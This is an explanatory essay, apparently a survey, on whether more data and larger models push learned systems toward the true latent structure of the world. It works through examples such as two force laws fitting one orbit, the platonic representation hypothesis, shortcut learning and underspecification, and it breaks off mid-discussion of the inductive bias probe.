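# Do More Data and Larger Models Force Learned Models Toward the True Structure of the World?

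## What it means for a model to recover the structure behind its data

Machine-learning systems learn mostly by prediction. A language model trains by predicting the next word of a text, a video model by predicting the next frame, and a robot's internal simulator by predicting what will happen when the arm moves. These data depend on unobserved variables, such as people's intentions, the masses of objects and the forces between them. Researchers call these variables and the rules that govern them the latent structure of the data. They have long asked whether a model that predicts well enough, from enough data, must learn that structure or can predict just as well using a different one.

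The usual comparison is between Johannes Kepler and Isaac Newton. In the 17th century Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicted planetary positions with near-perfect precision, but it could not explain why the orbits were ellipses or help with problems other than the paths of planets. Newton's laws later explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask whether foundation models (large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks) make the same step from Kepler to Newton.

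### Hidden states and what sensors record

The state of the world at any moment includes where the objects are, how fast they move, what colour they are and where the light comes from. A model never receives this state directly. It receives a record of it, such as a camera image, a set of sensor readings or a sentence. The observation function maps the state to that record, and *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) compares it to rendering a three-dimensional scene as a picture. If s is the state and g the observation function, the model receives only x = g(s), and g can mix the state variables thoroughly. In an image, for example, moving a lamp or turning the camera changes nearly every pixel.

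A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers at every layer, and the list at a chosen layer is the network's representation of that input. Ideally, the encoder, the part of the network that computes the representation, would undo the observation function, so that the numbers stand for position and speed instead of patterns of pixels. To check whether it does, researchers often train a probe, a small extra model that predicts a chosen quantity, such as the speed of a ball, from the representation.

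The term "world model" has no settled meaning, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) acknowledges in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*. People apply it to video generators, game-playing agents and robot controllers. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes world models as causal abstractions, which capture why something happens as well as what happens next. Vafa and colleagues require only a set of states and a map from each input to its state. For the question of recovery, the most useful definition is a learned model of how the state of an environment changes, often given an agent's actions.

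Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) spell this version out in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. Their world model has an encoder, which infers a representation from past observations and actions, and a learned dynamics function, which predicts the next representation from the current one and the agent's next action. The environment has an observation function g, which maps states to observations, and true dynamics f, which carry one state to the next. The model represents the world well to the extent that its encoder undoes g and its dynamics function matches f.

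### One orbit, two force laws

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give an example small enough to work through in full. An object moves in a plane around a fixed centre, and its state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The pull toward the centre follows one of two candidate laws. Under inverse-square attraction, as in Newton's gravity, the inward acceleration at distance r is 1/r², so the pull weakens with distance. Under a linear restoring force, as in an ideal spring, the acceleration is r, so the pull grows with distance. Yuan and Liu choose units in which both laws give an acceleration of 1 at radius 1.

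If the object starts at radius 1 and moves sideways at speed 1, it stays on a circle when its inward acceleration is 1, the speed squared divided by the radius. Both laws give this acceleration, so they produce the same circle, with the object in the same place at every instant. Even an endless recording without noise would fit both laws equally well. For this recording the laws are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give every available observation the same probability. Any weighted average of the two, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other, also gives a pull of strength 1 at radius 1, so a continuum of force laws fits the recording.

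The laws predict different motions once the object starts somewhere else. If it is released from rest at radius 2, inverse-square attraction gives an initial inward acceleration of 1/4, while the restoring force gives 2. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted distances from the centre already differ by about 0.14. Setting the starting condition from outside, instead of only observing motion that occurs on its own, is an intervention.

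### Prediction, state and dynamics

A model can succeed on the orbit to three different degrees, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the next.

The weakest sense of recovery is predictive fit, which means that the model predicts well on data from the same source as its training data. A model can predict the next position on the circle perfectly without either force law, by turning the position by a fixed angle at each time step. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts well on the training data without using the structure that generates them.

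A stronger result is that the representation holds the true state, up to some harmless transformation. Suppose a network's four numbers are the true position and velocity, measured along axes turned by 30 degrees. Turning the axes back recovers the original values, and the distances between states are the same in both sets of axes. Klindt and colleagues aim for this kind of recovery, in which the representation equals the true variables after a rotation or reflection. They prove that planning in the rotated coordinates gives the same plan at the same cost as planning in the true ones, provided that the costs do not depend on the direction of the axes.

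Other transformations do more damage, even when they lose no information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a simulated cart with a hinged pole that a controller has to swing upright, and passed its true state through up to three layers of invertible scrambling before giving it to a world model. The model, LeWM, which learns by predicting its own next representation, solved the task with no scrambling and with one layer, but failed with two or more. Scale is a less clear case. With an uncalibrated distance gauge, an orbit of radius 2 measured by a gauge that halves every distance gives the same readings as an orbit of radius 1 measured by an accurate one. Yuan and Liu count a law as recovered only when a known physical reference fixes the scale, though they accept a law up to an unknown scale as a legitimate target of a different kind.

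The orbit also shows how a probe can mislead. On the circle, the velocity is always the position turned by a right angle, so the whole state depends on a single number, the angle. A probe could read all four coordinates of position and velocity perfectly from a representation that contained only the angle, even though that representation could not describe an object at rest at radius 2.

In the strongest result, the model also has the right dynamics, so its predictions still hold after an intervention. Two networks could both represent position and velocity perfectly, one with the inverse-square law and the other with the restoring force. No probe for position and velocity would tell them apart, but a release at radius 2 would. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider turn this idea into a measurable condition. Given a state and an action, one can either let the environment move and then encode the result,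 or encode the state first and then apply the learned dynamics. They call a model faithful if both routes always arrive at the same representation and different states never share a representation. Their score, latent rollout consistency, measures how well the two routes agree over several steps, and it is 100% for a faithful model however many steps it predicts.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three world models, LeWM, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on three simple control tasks, and none of them solved the tasks from camera images using faithful dynamics. On the cart task, they gave TD-MPC2 a single camera frame plus the true velocities. A probe recovered the velocities from its representation with less than 2% of the error of a control probe with shuffled targets, and its controller earned nearly the same reward as a version that received the full state (865 against 878). But after 30 predicted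 steps, its consistency was 5%. LeWM, however, reached 99.9% on the same task when it received the true state directly. The tasks are small and deterministic, and they present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, without claiming that every such system fails.

The way an agent chooses its actions can also hide the dynamics. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats recovering the state and recovering its response to actions as separate problems. In the paper's setting, the next state is As + Ba plus noise, where the matrix A describes how the state s evolves by itself and B describes the effect of the action a. Suppose the agent always picks its action by a fixed rule, a = Ks. The data then depend only on the sum A + BK, and many pairs of A and B give the same sum. More generally,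 a model can have a tiny training error and still be badly wrong about actions the agent seldom tried.

Anyone claiming that a model has recovered a law must also specify the region where the two agree. Yuan and Liu measure the gap between two laws by averaging the squared difference between their accelerations over a chosen set of states. The gap between the two orbit laws is about 1.24 over radii from 1 to 2, and zero on the circle alone. Under this measure, two formulas that give the same accelerations throughout the region count as the same law.

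### What "scale" means

Researchers who argue about whether scale will produce the true structure may mean any of three things, which developers tend to increase together.

More of the same data means more samples from the same source under the same conditions, which for the orbit means more laps. Extra laps average out the noise in the gauge, but they only make more precise a prediction that both laws already share. Yuan and Liu calculate that, with only circular orbits and both laws equally likely at the outset, the best possible test picks the wrong law half the time, however many laps it uses.

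More varied data means records from conditions that the earlier data did not cover, such as the release at radius 2. If the gauge has random errors of about 0.1, not much smaller than the gap of 0.14 between the two predictions, the best test picks the wrong law about 25% of the time after one release and 0.3% of the time after sixteen. So repetition helps once the experiment separates the laws. New conditions don't always separate them, however. If we release the object at rest from a radius of about 1.03 and read its distance once, 0.6 time units later, the two laws predict the same reading, although the paths in between differ.

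The Physical Intelligence Team puts the most weight on variety. It assumes that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system can generalise, while architecture and computing power affect only how efficiently the system approaches that limit. The team would draw most of that diversity from internet video, which covers a huge range of situations. But the learner cannot choose the starting conditions in such video, and Yuan and Liu say that their guarantees of recovery do not extend to passive video.

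Larger models have more parameters and can express a wider range of functions, so they may fit data that smaller ones could not. On the circular orbit, however, both laws already have zero error, and the limit that Yuan and Liu derive applies to every learning method, whatever its size. Size could still affect which of the tied explanations a network learns, through its inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some equally good fits over others. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that larger networks have a stronger bias toward simple explanations. Whether this helps depends on which explanation is simpler. The restoring force is, if anything, the shorter formula, so a learner with a strong bias toward simplicity could settle on it even in a world where gravity holds.

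### The positions in dispute

Huh and colleagues argue that neural networks with different designs and kinds of training data are converging on a shared representation of reality, which they call the platonic representation. In their view, more tasks, more data and larger models all narrow the set of representations that work, until only a statistical model of the world that produced the data remains.

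Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can predict very well by using shortcuts. Their network accurately predicted simulated planetary orbits, but when they adapted it to predict forces, its output followed a law of gravity that made no physical sense.

The structure behind the data is identifiable when every model that fits the data perfectly has the same latent structure, up to a stated transformation such as a rotation. Klindt and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Yuan and Liu prove that models recover this structure under stated conditions on the world, the learner and the data. Yuan and Liu also characterise which sets of experiments can identify a law.

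## The case that scale drives models toward a shared picture of reality

In the platonic representation hypothesis, different networks converge by increasingly placing the same items close together and the same items far apart. Huh and colleagues attribute this to the networks all learning from traces of one world. A photograph and its caption are two projections of the same scene, so a network that models photographs well and a network that models text well both have to capture the regularities of the scenes behind them. As both improve, their representations should grow more alike. The word "platonic" refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by the shadows they cast on a wall; the training data correspond to the shadows.

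The hypothesis is that networks come to agree with one another and that what they agree on reflects reality. They could agree without being right, for example if they all learned the same shortcut. Huh and colleagues support the first claim mainly with experiments and the second mainly with a mathematical argument about an idealised world.

### Measuring agreement

Huh and colleagues compare two networks' representations by checking whether they place the same items near each other. Comparing the representations number by number would make no sense, because they may differ in length and a given position may mean different things in each. The researchers use a set of items that both networks can process, such as pictures paired with captions. For each item, they list its k nearest neighbours in each network's representation and divide the number of neighbours the two lists share by k. The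 average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is 1 when both lists contain the same neighbours for every item and 0 when they share none for any item.

Suppose there are five items, k is 2, and each network places the items on a single line, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The vision model puts the dog at 0, the wolf at 1, the cat at 3, the car at 10 and the truck at 12. The language model, working from captions, puts the dog at 0, the cat at 1, the wolf at 4, the truck at 6 and the car at 9.

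| Item | Two nearest in the vision model | Two nearest in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | truck, cat | 0.5 |
| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Car | truck, cat | truck, wolf | 0.5 |
| Truck | car, cat | wolf, car | 0.5 |

The score is 3.5/5, or 0.7. This is only 0.2 above the 0.5 expected by chance, because two random lists of two neighbours from four candidates overlap by half on average. For k neighbours among b items, the chance score is k/(b − 1), which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items.

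Huh and colleagues chose this score partly because it ignores everything outside the neighbourhoods. They doubt that it matters exactly how far apart two models place an orange and Bill Gates. They had first tried centred kernel alignment, which uses the similarities between all pairs of items, and found only a very weak trend. With the neighbourhood score, the trend became clearer as they made the neighbourhood smaller. So their evidence is mostly about which items are close to each other, and much less about the overall layout.

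### Vision models, language models and a score of 0.16

Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on 19 image-classification tasks, training only a linear classifier on top of each model's representation. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then measured alignment on 1,000 images from Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes, with k set to 10. The models that solved many tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied more. However, 49 of the 78 models share one small architecture and one training objective and differ only in the images they learned from, so the experiment varies the data much more than the design.

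The other experiment compares networks trained on different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models from three families. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions, aligned best, and its alignment fell after further training on image classification alone. That fall fits the hypothesis, since a narrow task should put less pressure on a model to learn a general representation.

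However, the scores rise only to 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. This is about sixteen times the chance level of 0.01, but that comparison slightly overstates the result, because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models, and other researchers have since re-measured the trend.

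The experiment ranks language models by how well they predict text, which usually improves with size and data together, so it can't separate the effect of model size from that of more data. Language models more aligned with a vision model also do better on tests of common sense and mathematics, but a generally better model could score higher on both alignment and the tests without either causing the other.

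Older experiments support the same conclusion by a different method. Huh and colleagues cite Lenc and Vedaldi, who in 2015 joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a small learned connection. The combined network worked well, even though one network was trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of scenes. Merullo and colleagues later connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the pair could caption images and answer questions about them.

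### Why more tasks and larger networks might narrow the choice

Training produces one network out of the many that a given architecture can express. Huh and colleagues argue that the range of networks training could produce narrows as scale increases.

Every training example and every task rules out some representations. A representation that supports both naming animals and judging distances must keep more information than one that supports only naming, so fewer representations qualify. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis, and they point out that common training objectives already combine many tasks. For example, predicting the next word of a text can require arithmetic, geography or a guess at someone's motives.

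However, adding tasks narrows the choice only if the new tasks distinguish between the remaining candidates. More tasks about the circular orbit, for example, would never distinguish between the two force laws.

A small network may be unable to express the best representation, and two small networks may then learn different approximations of it. A larger network can express more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them, and training is more likely to find it. Huh and colleagues call this the capacity hypothesis. It assumes that a best representation exists and that it is the same, or nearly the same, for networks with different training objectives.

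Two large networks that give identical answers on all the training data could still work very differently inside, since a network with a billion parameters can recognise a dog in needlessly complicated ways. To explain why they would converge anyway, Huh and colleagues rely on networks' tendency to find simple fits, which they call simplicity bias. They add that the fundamental laws of nature may also be simple, in which case a simple fit would tend to resemble them, although the same bias can also favour shortcuts.

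### From pairs of observations to the statistics of the world

Huh and colleagues work out one candidate for what contrastive learners would converge on. These learners train by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. SimCLR, which learns from images, and SimCSE, which learns from sentences, both work roughly this way.

Their idealised world is a sequence of separate events, and an observation function turns each event into an observation such as an image or a word. Let P(a, b) be the probability that observations a and b form a pair from the same short window of time, and let P(a) and P(b) be how often each appears overall. The learner receives a pair and has to judge whether it is a nearby pair or a random one. Nearby pairs make up a share q of the training pairs. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds that the pair is a nearby one are:

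q · P(a, b) / [(1 − q) · P(a) · P(b)]

The learner has a representation f, and it scores a pair by the inner product f(a) · f(b), which means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the results. A logistic function turns this score into a probability. The training loss is lowest when that probability is correct, which happens when the score equals the logarithm of the correct odds:

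f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + log [q / (1 − q)]

The final term is the same for every pair. The term before it is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose forks and knives each make up 1% of observations, and a fork with a knife makes up 0.5% of the nearby pairs. If forks and knives were unrelated, that share would be 0.01%, so the ratio is 50 and the PMI is log 50, or about 3.9. The PMI is zero for two things that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative for two that occur together less often. With equal numbers of nearby and random pairs, the final term is zero and the best learner gives the fork and knife a similarity of about 3.9.

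This holds exactly only if vectors with the required inner products exist. Huh and colleagues prove that they do when the world is smooth enough. Their proof assumes that different events never occur together more often than chance, that the PMI values for pairs of different events all lie in a narrow band, and that each event tends strongly to recur near itself. The fork and knife break these conditions. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and Huh and colleagues expect that others could relax them, since rough convergence doesn't need an exact match.

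To extend this result from observations to the world, Huh and colleagues assume that the observation function is one-to-one, so that each event always produces the same observation and no two events produce the same one. Observations a and b then occur close together exactly when their events do, so the observations have the same probabilities and PMI as the events. The same holds for any other one-to-one observation function. If one learner sees images and another reads text about the same events, both arrive at the PMI of the events, apart from a constant, and their similarities match.

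The argument depends heavily on the one-to-one assumption. If a sensor always gives different readings for different states of the world, it loses no information, and undoing the observation function is only a matter of relabelling. A single photograph of a moving ball breaks the assumption, because the same picture fits many speeds. Huh and colleagues also allow an "event" to be just an index for observations, with no physical meaning.

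The derivation also recovers less than a full world model. The window counts both orders of a pair alike, so a film has the same PMI played forwards or backwards. A learner that reaches this optimum has captured which events occur together, but not which events lead to others.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colour. From a standard set of small photographs, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels no more than 4 pixels apart, calculated the PMI of each pair of colours, and placed the colours in three dimensions so that a high PMI meant a short distance. They also put each of 20 colour words into three simple sentences and placed the words in three dimensions using the distances between two language models' representations of those sentences. Both layouts roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space designed so that colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. Text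 and images led to similar structures here, but the test was small, with 20 words and three dimensions, and the researchers rotated, rescaled and flipped each layout to fit CIELAB as well as possible before comparing them.

### Tasks that pin down the hidden variables

The multitask argument implies that the set of workable representations shrinks, but not by how much. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove that, in one case, a few tasks are enough to force a model to represent the true variables.

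Vafidis and colleagues study a learner that receives a stream of measurements of a hidden point with D coordinates, each scrambled by a function that loses no information. The learner must answer several yes-or-no questions at once, each asking on which side of a straight boundary the point lies, and it gives its answers as probabilities. They prove that the learner's internal state must contain the best available estimate of the point if those probabilities are exactly right, the measurements contain some noise, and the boundaries face in at least D independent directions. With the usual output functions, a linear probe can read that estimate off almost exactly. If there are many more questions than dimensions and the boundaries have random directions, the network also represents the coordinates at right angles to each other.

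The proof works like finding a position from distances. Suppose a learner averages noisy measurements of a point in a plane, leaving an error of about 0.1, and estimates the probability that each coordinate is above zero. If it gives 84% for the first coordinate, its estimate of that coordinate must be about one error-width above zero, at 0.1. If it gives 16% for the second, its estimate is one error-width below, at −0.1. The two probabilities determine the estimated point. Without noise, the learner would always answer 0% or 100%, which would show whether each coordinate is above zero but not how far it is from zero.

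Vafidis and colleagues then trained recurrent networks and GPT-2-style transformers on such questions. Once there were at least as many questions as dimensions, the networks learned representations that generalised to points unlike those in training. The theorem also shows that a learner whose answers have independent errors still encodes the point, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of questions.

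This theorem is probably the clearest support for the multitask argument, and it gives a specific number of independent tasks, equal to the number of hidden dimensions. But it assumes that the tasks are about the true variables and have boundaries that are straight in the true coordinates. If no task depends on a variable, the theorem gives no reason to expect that variable in the representation. The hidden point also stays fixed while the learner observes it, so the theorem doesn't cover dynamics.

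### Translating between models without a dictionary

If different models have the same geometry, it should be possible to translate one model's representations into another's without examples of matching pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text-embedding models, which represent each passage of text as a single vector, with passages of similar meaning close together. They call the underlying claim the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, though unlike the original, it covers only models with the same kind of data and the same training objective.

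Their system, vec2vec, trains on a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages, so it never sees the same text in both forms. It learns to map each model's vectors into a common space and out again. Training pushes translated vectors to be indistinguishable from real ones, to return to their starting point when translated back, and to preserve the similarities between passages. To test the system, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's vector and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real vectors in the target model belonged to the same passage. For pairs built on different underlying language models, it did for 82% to 100% of passages, compared with about 1 in 8,192 by chance. Some pairs built on the same underlying model don't test the method, because their vectors matched almost perfectly without any translation.

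Accuracy stayed high on tweets, except for one pair at 53%, but on medical records it fell to between 1% and 60% for pairs with different underlying models. Translating from text-only models into CLIP's space was at most 35% accurate, and accuracy was zero for some pairs. The method also needs a fair amount of data. In one pair, cutting one model's vectors from a million to 50,000 lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, and cutting them to 10,000 lowered it to 1%. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

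Still, success on ordinary text is hard to explain unless the models arrange their passages in closely similar ways. This agreement is much higher than the 0.16 between vision and language models, which is not surprising because these models all learned from text.

### Molecules, materials and brains

Scientific models are a useful test because their data come from a definite physical system. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, some read the three-dimensional positions of its atoms, and some are ordinary language models. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best model. Models that read strings also agreed with models that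 read atomic positions, more closely than the highest agreement the paper cites between vision and language models. The researchers' explanation is that the molecules in that dataset are close to their most stable shapes, so a string that describes the bonds leaves out little about the molecule.

Two of their findings complicate a simple reading of the results. Training data shaped the representations more than architecture did; two models of very similar design ended up with very different representations because one had learned from small molecules and the other from materials. And on structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models fell back on similar representations that carried little information. By one measure they agreed even more there than on familiar structures, though their errors were larger, so agreement between models can come from a shared failure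 to learn.

Huh and colleagues also expect networks to converge with brains, because brains face the same world. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that compare models with brain scans. They judged the evidence supportive overall, since larger models usually predict brain activity better. But one of the studies, by Lin and colleagues, found that this advantage shrank or reversed after controlling for the larger models' longer vectors. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words matched the brain about as well as those trained on billions, which suggests that extra data stops improving the match fairly early.

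### Agents that must contain a world model

All of this evidence is about representations, which at best capture the state of the world and how often things occur together. By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment changes.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state, taking a particular action there and landing in another state, and it may allow alternative sequences. Its depth is the number of steps. An agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times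 the best possible chance.

Richens and colleagues give a procedure that takes only the agent's choices and works out an estimate of every transition probability P. The error is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with probability 0.35, an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals up to depth 101 gives an estimate within 0.07 of the true value. Deeper goals and fewer failures both tighten this bound.

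The procedure offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.35. Its goal is to press the button 20 times and have the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of these outcomes. When k is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of about 0.58, so a perfect robot chooses it. When k is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of about 0.40, so the robot switches. An observer can infer from the switch that the door's probability of opening is roughly 6/20 to 7/20, without looking inside the robot.

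The theorem requires competence over several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is perfect only at immediate goals need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. Estimates can also be poor for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the same agent's estimate could be off by almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, agents that failed completely at some goals still gave accurate estimates on average, and the errors shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula.

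In this theorem, the agent receives the true state at every step, so it doesn't have to infer the state from observations. Its goals also refer to true states. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with only partial observations would have to learn about hidden variables.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that receive only partial observations and to agents that act partly at random, as long as the failure rate is below one half. The result covers even an agent for which all states look identical, because the goals are still about the true states. To choose the better bet, the agent must have the right probabilities, even if it can never tell whether it has won. Cifuentes points out that the conclusion fails if the goals are about observations instead, since an agent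 that sees nothing could then be perfect without any knowledge of the world. He adds that penalising slow agents might also break the result, because his proof uses a strategy that wanders at random until it succeeds.

This matters for the question of scale because people mostly train and test AI systems on what they can observe. The theorem also shows only that competence implies a world model, not that more data or a larger network will produce the competence. The required competence is demanding, since the agent has to bring about outcomes throughout its environment, which a video model that only watches orbits doesn't have to do. Richens and colleagues note that even an agent this competent may not need to know which of two variables causes the other if both change at the same moment.

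### Where the hypothesis stops, according to its authors

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. Real sensors record different things. Language can't fully convey what it is like to see a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech." For such cases they suggest a weaker version, in which the information shared by two kinds of data and the capacity of each model limit how closely the models can align. As a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed image captions to various lengths. Longer captions gave better alignment between language and vision models, as the weaker version predicts.

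They also accept that convergence is uneven. Robotics, for example, has no standard way to represent the state of the world, and slow, expensive hardware limits the data. Some of the convergence could come from the people who build the models. Researchers often aim for systems that reason like humans, and they favour designs that run well on available chips. Both preferences would make models more alike even if the models were not getting closer to reality.

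The hypothesis covers only systems that have to do many tasks well. Huh and colleagues say that for a single purpose, such as keeping a car in its lane, shortcuts detached from reality may work and may even be more efficient. That efficiency would matter more if energy or computing power began to limit scaling. They expect larger models to make fewer false statements, but only if future training data are diverse enough and preserve enough information about the world, and they say the data may not meet these conditions.

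## The case that good prediction can rest on shortcuts

Sceptics think shortcuts are common well beyond single-purpose systems. Their best evidence comes from simulated worlds and games, where experimenters know the exact rules and can check whether an accurate network has learned them.

### Rules that fail when conditions change

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on new examples from the training source but fails on examples from a different source, where the intended rule still works.

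Their toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position would sort these pictures perfectly. The network learned the position rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Testing on more pictures with the original arrangement would not have exposed the problem, because all three rules work equally well on them.

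Models also use shortcuts on real data. Some image classifiers recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. One system for detecting pneumonia learned to identify the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray, and relied partly on how common pneumonia was at that hospital. Geirhos and colleagues argue that bigger datasets rarely remove such shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, so collecting more photographs mostly repeats the association.

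D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a broader problem, in which a training procedure could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They call such a procedure underspecified. Their example is a standard epidemic model in which infected people pass the disease on at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data are therefore enough to estimate that difference, but not β and D separately.

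For example, suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.3 a day. A disease with β = 0.4 that lasts ten days fits (0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3), and so does one with β = 1.3 that lasts one day (1.3 − 1 = 0.3). The two produce the same early curve, but at the peak the longer disease infects about 40% of the population at once and the shorter one about 3%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of the duration, D. They had simulated the data from the same kind of model, so the model could represent the true disease, but the early data were not enough to distinguish it from the others. In practice, epidemiologists add outside information, such as how long patients carry the virus.

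This resembles the two force laws on the circular orbit. It differs from cases where the misleading cue is the best predictor. Surgeons' ink marks around a suspicious mole, for example, can reflect information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate classifier for that dataset has to use them. Two separately trained networks should then share the same defect, whereas under underspecification they should fail differently, even if they differ only in their random starting point.

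D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of this pattern in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In genetics, they built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from DNA, each using different representatives from groups of closely correlated genetic variants. All did about equally well on the mostly British population that supplied the training data. Their accuracy varied widely on people outside that population, and a model's rank on the British data barely predicted its rank outside that population (correlation 0.135).

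### Why a preference for simplicity can favour the shortcut

Huh and colleagues expect simplicity bias to break such ties in favour of the truth. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the bias when both a simple and a complex cue are available. Each of their images had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image.

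They then shuffled one half at a time among the images. The networks did no better than chance when the digits were shuffled, but performed as well as before when the photographs were shuffled. The networks had learned to use only the digits, although the photographs contained everything they needed.

Shah and colleagues also measured simplicity exactly in artificial data, as the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. Networks trained on this data relied on the simplest feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. Combining several networks, a common way to improve reliability, did not solve the problem. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern holds beyond these artificial datasets.

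Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for simple rules by treating learning as compression. The best rule minimizes the combined length of the rule and the corrections needed where it is wrong. Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and the true rule takes 500. If the shortcut is wrong on 1% of examples, the corrections take about 0.08 bits per example, so the true rule gives a shorter total after roughly 5,600 examples. If the shortcut is never wrong on the training source, its total stays shorter however many examples arrive.

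Simplicity also depends on the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports a similar experiment with digits and photographs. In it, changing only the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input, shifted a network's reliance from one half to the other. So even if the laws of nature are simple, they may not be simple for a particular network to learn.

### A network that predicts orbits

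Vafa and colleagues tested whether a large network learns a known law of physics. They used Newton's laws to simulate solar systems with up to ten planets, leaving out the planets' pull on one another because it is weak. They recorded positions every week in half the sequences and every six months in the rest.

They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict what came next in each sequence. The model had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. Each token, the unit in which a transformer reads data, gave a horizontal or vertical coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins.

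The network predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

Kepler's ellipses would also predict orbits well, so this accuracy can't show whether the network learned Newton's mechanics. Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to test this. It measures how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task, whereas other probes read quantities out of a representation. Their reasoning is that a few examples leave gaps, and how the network fills them shows which situations it treats as alike.

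The steps are easiest to follow in another of their test worlds, a line with five positions. An agent starts at position 1 and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The researchers first train a network to predict the next move. They then label each position 0 or 1 at random and fine-tune the network (briefly continue its training) on 100 sequences with those labels. The fine-tuned network then labels new sequences. They repeat this for 100 random labellings, starting each time from the original network.

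If the network's states match the true positions, it should always give "right, right, left" and "right, stay" the same label, since they end in the same place. The label for "right, right" should match theirs only about half the time, because that sequence ends in a different position with its own random label. One score measures agreement between sequences that end in the same state, and another measures how well the network separates sequences that end in different states. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both are needed because a network that gives every sequence the same label would score 1 on agreement and 0 on separation.

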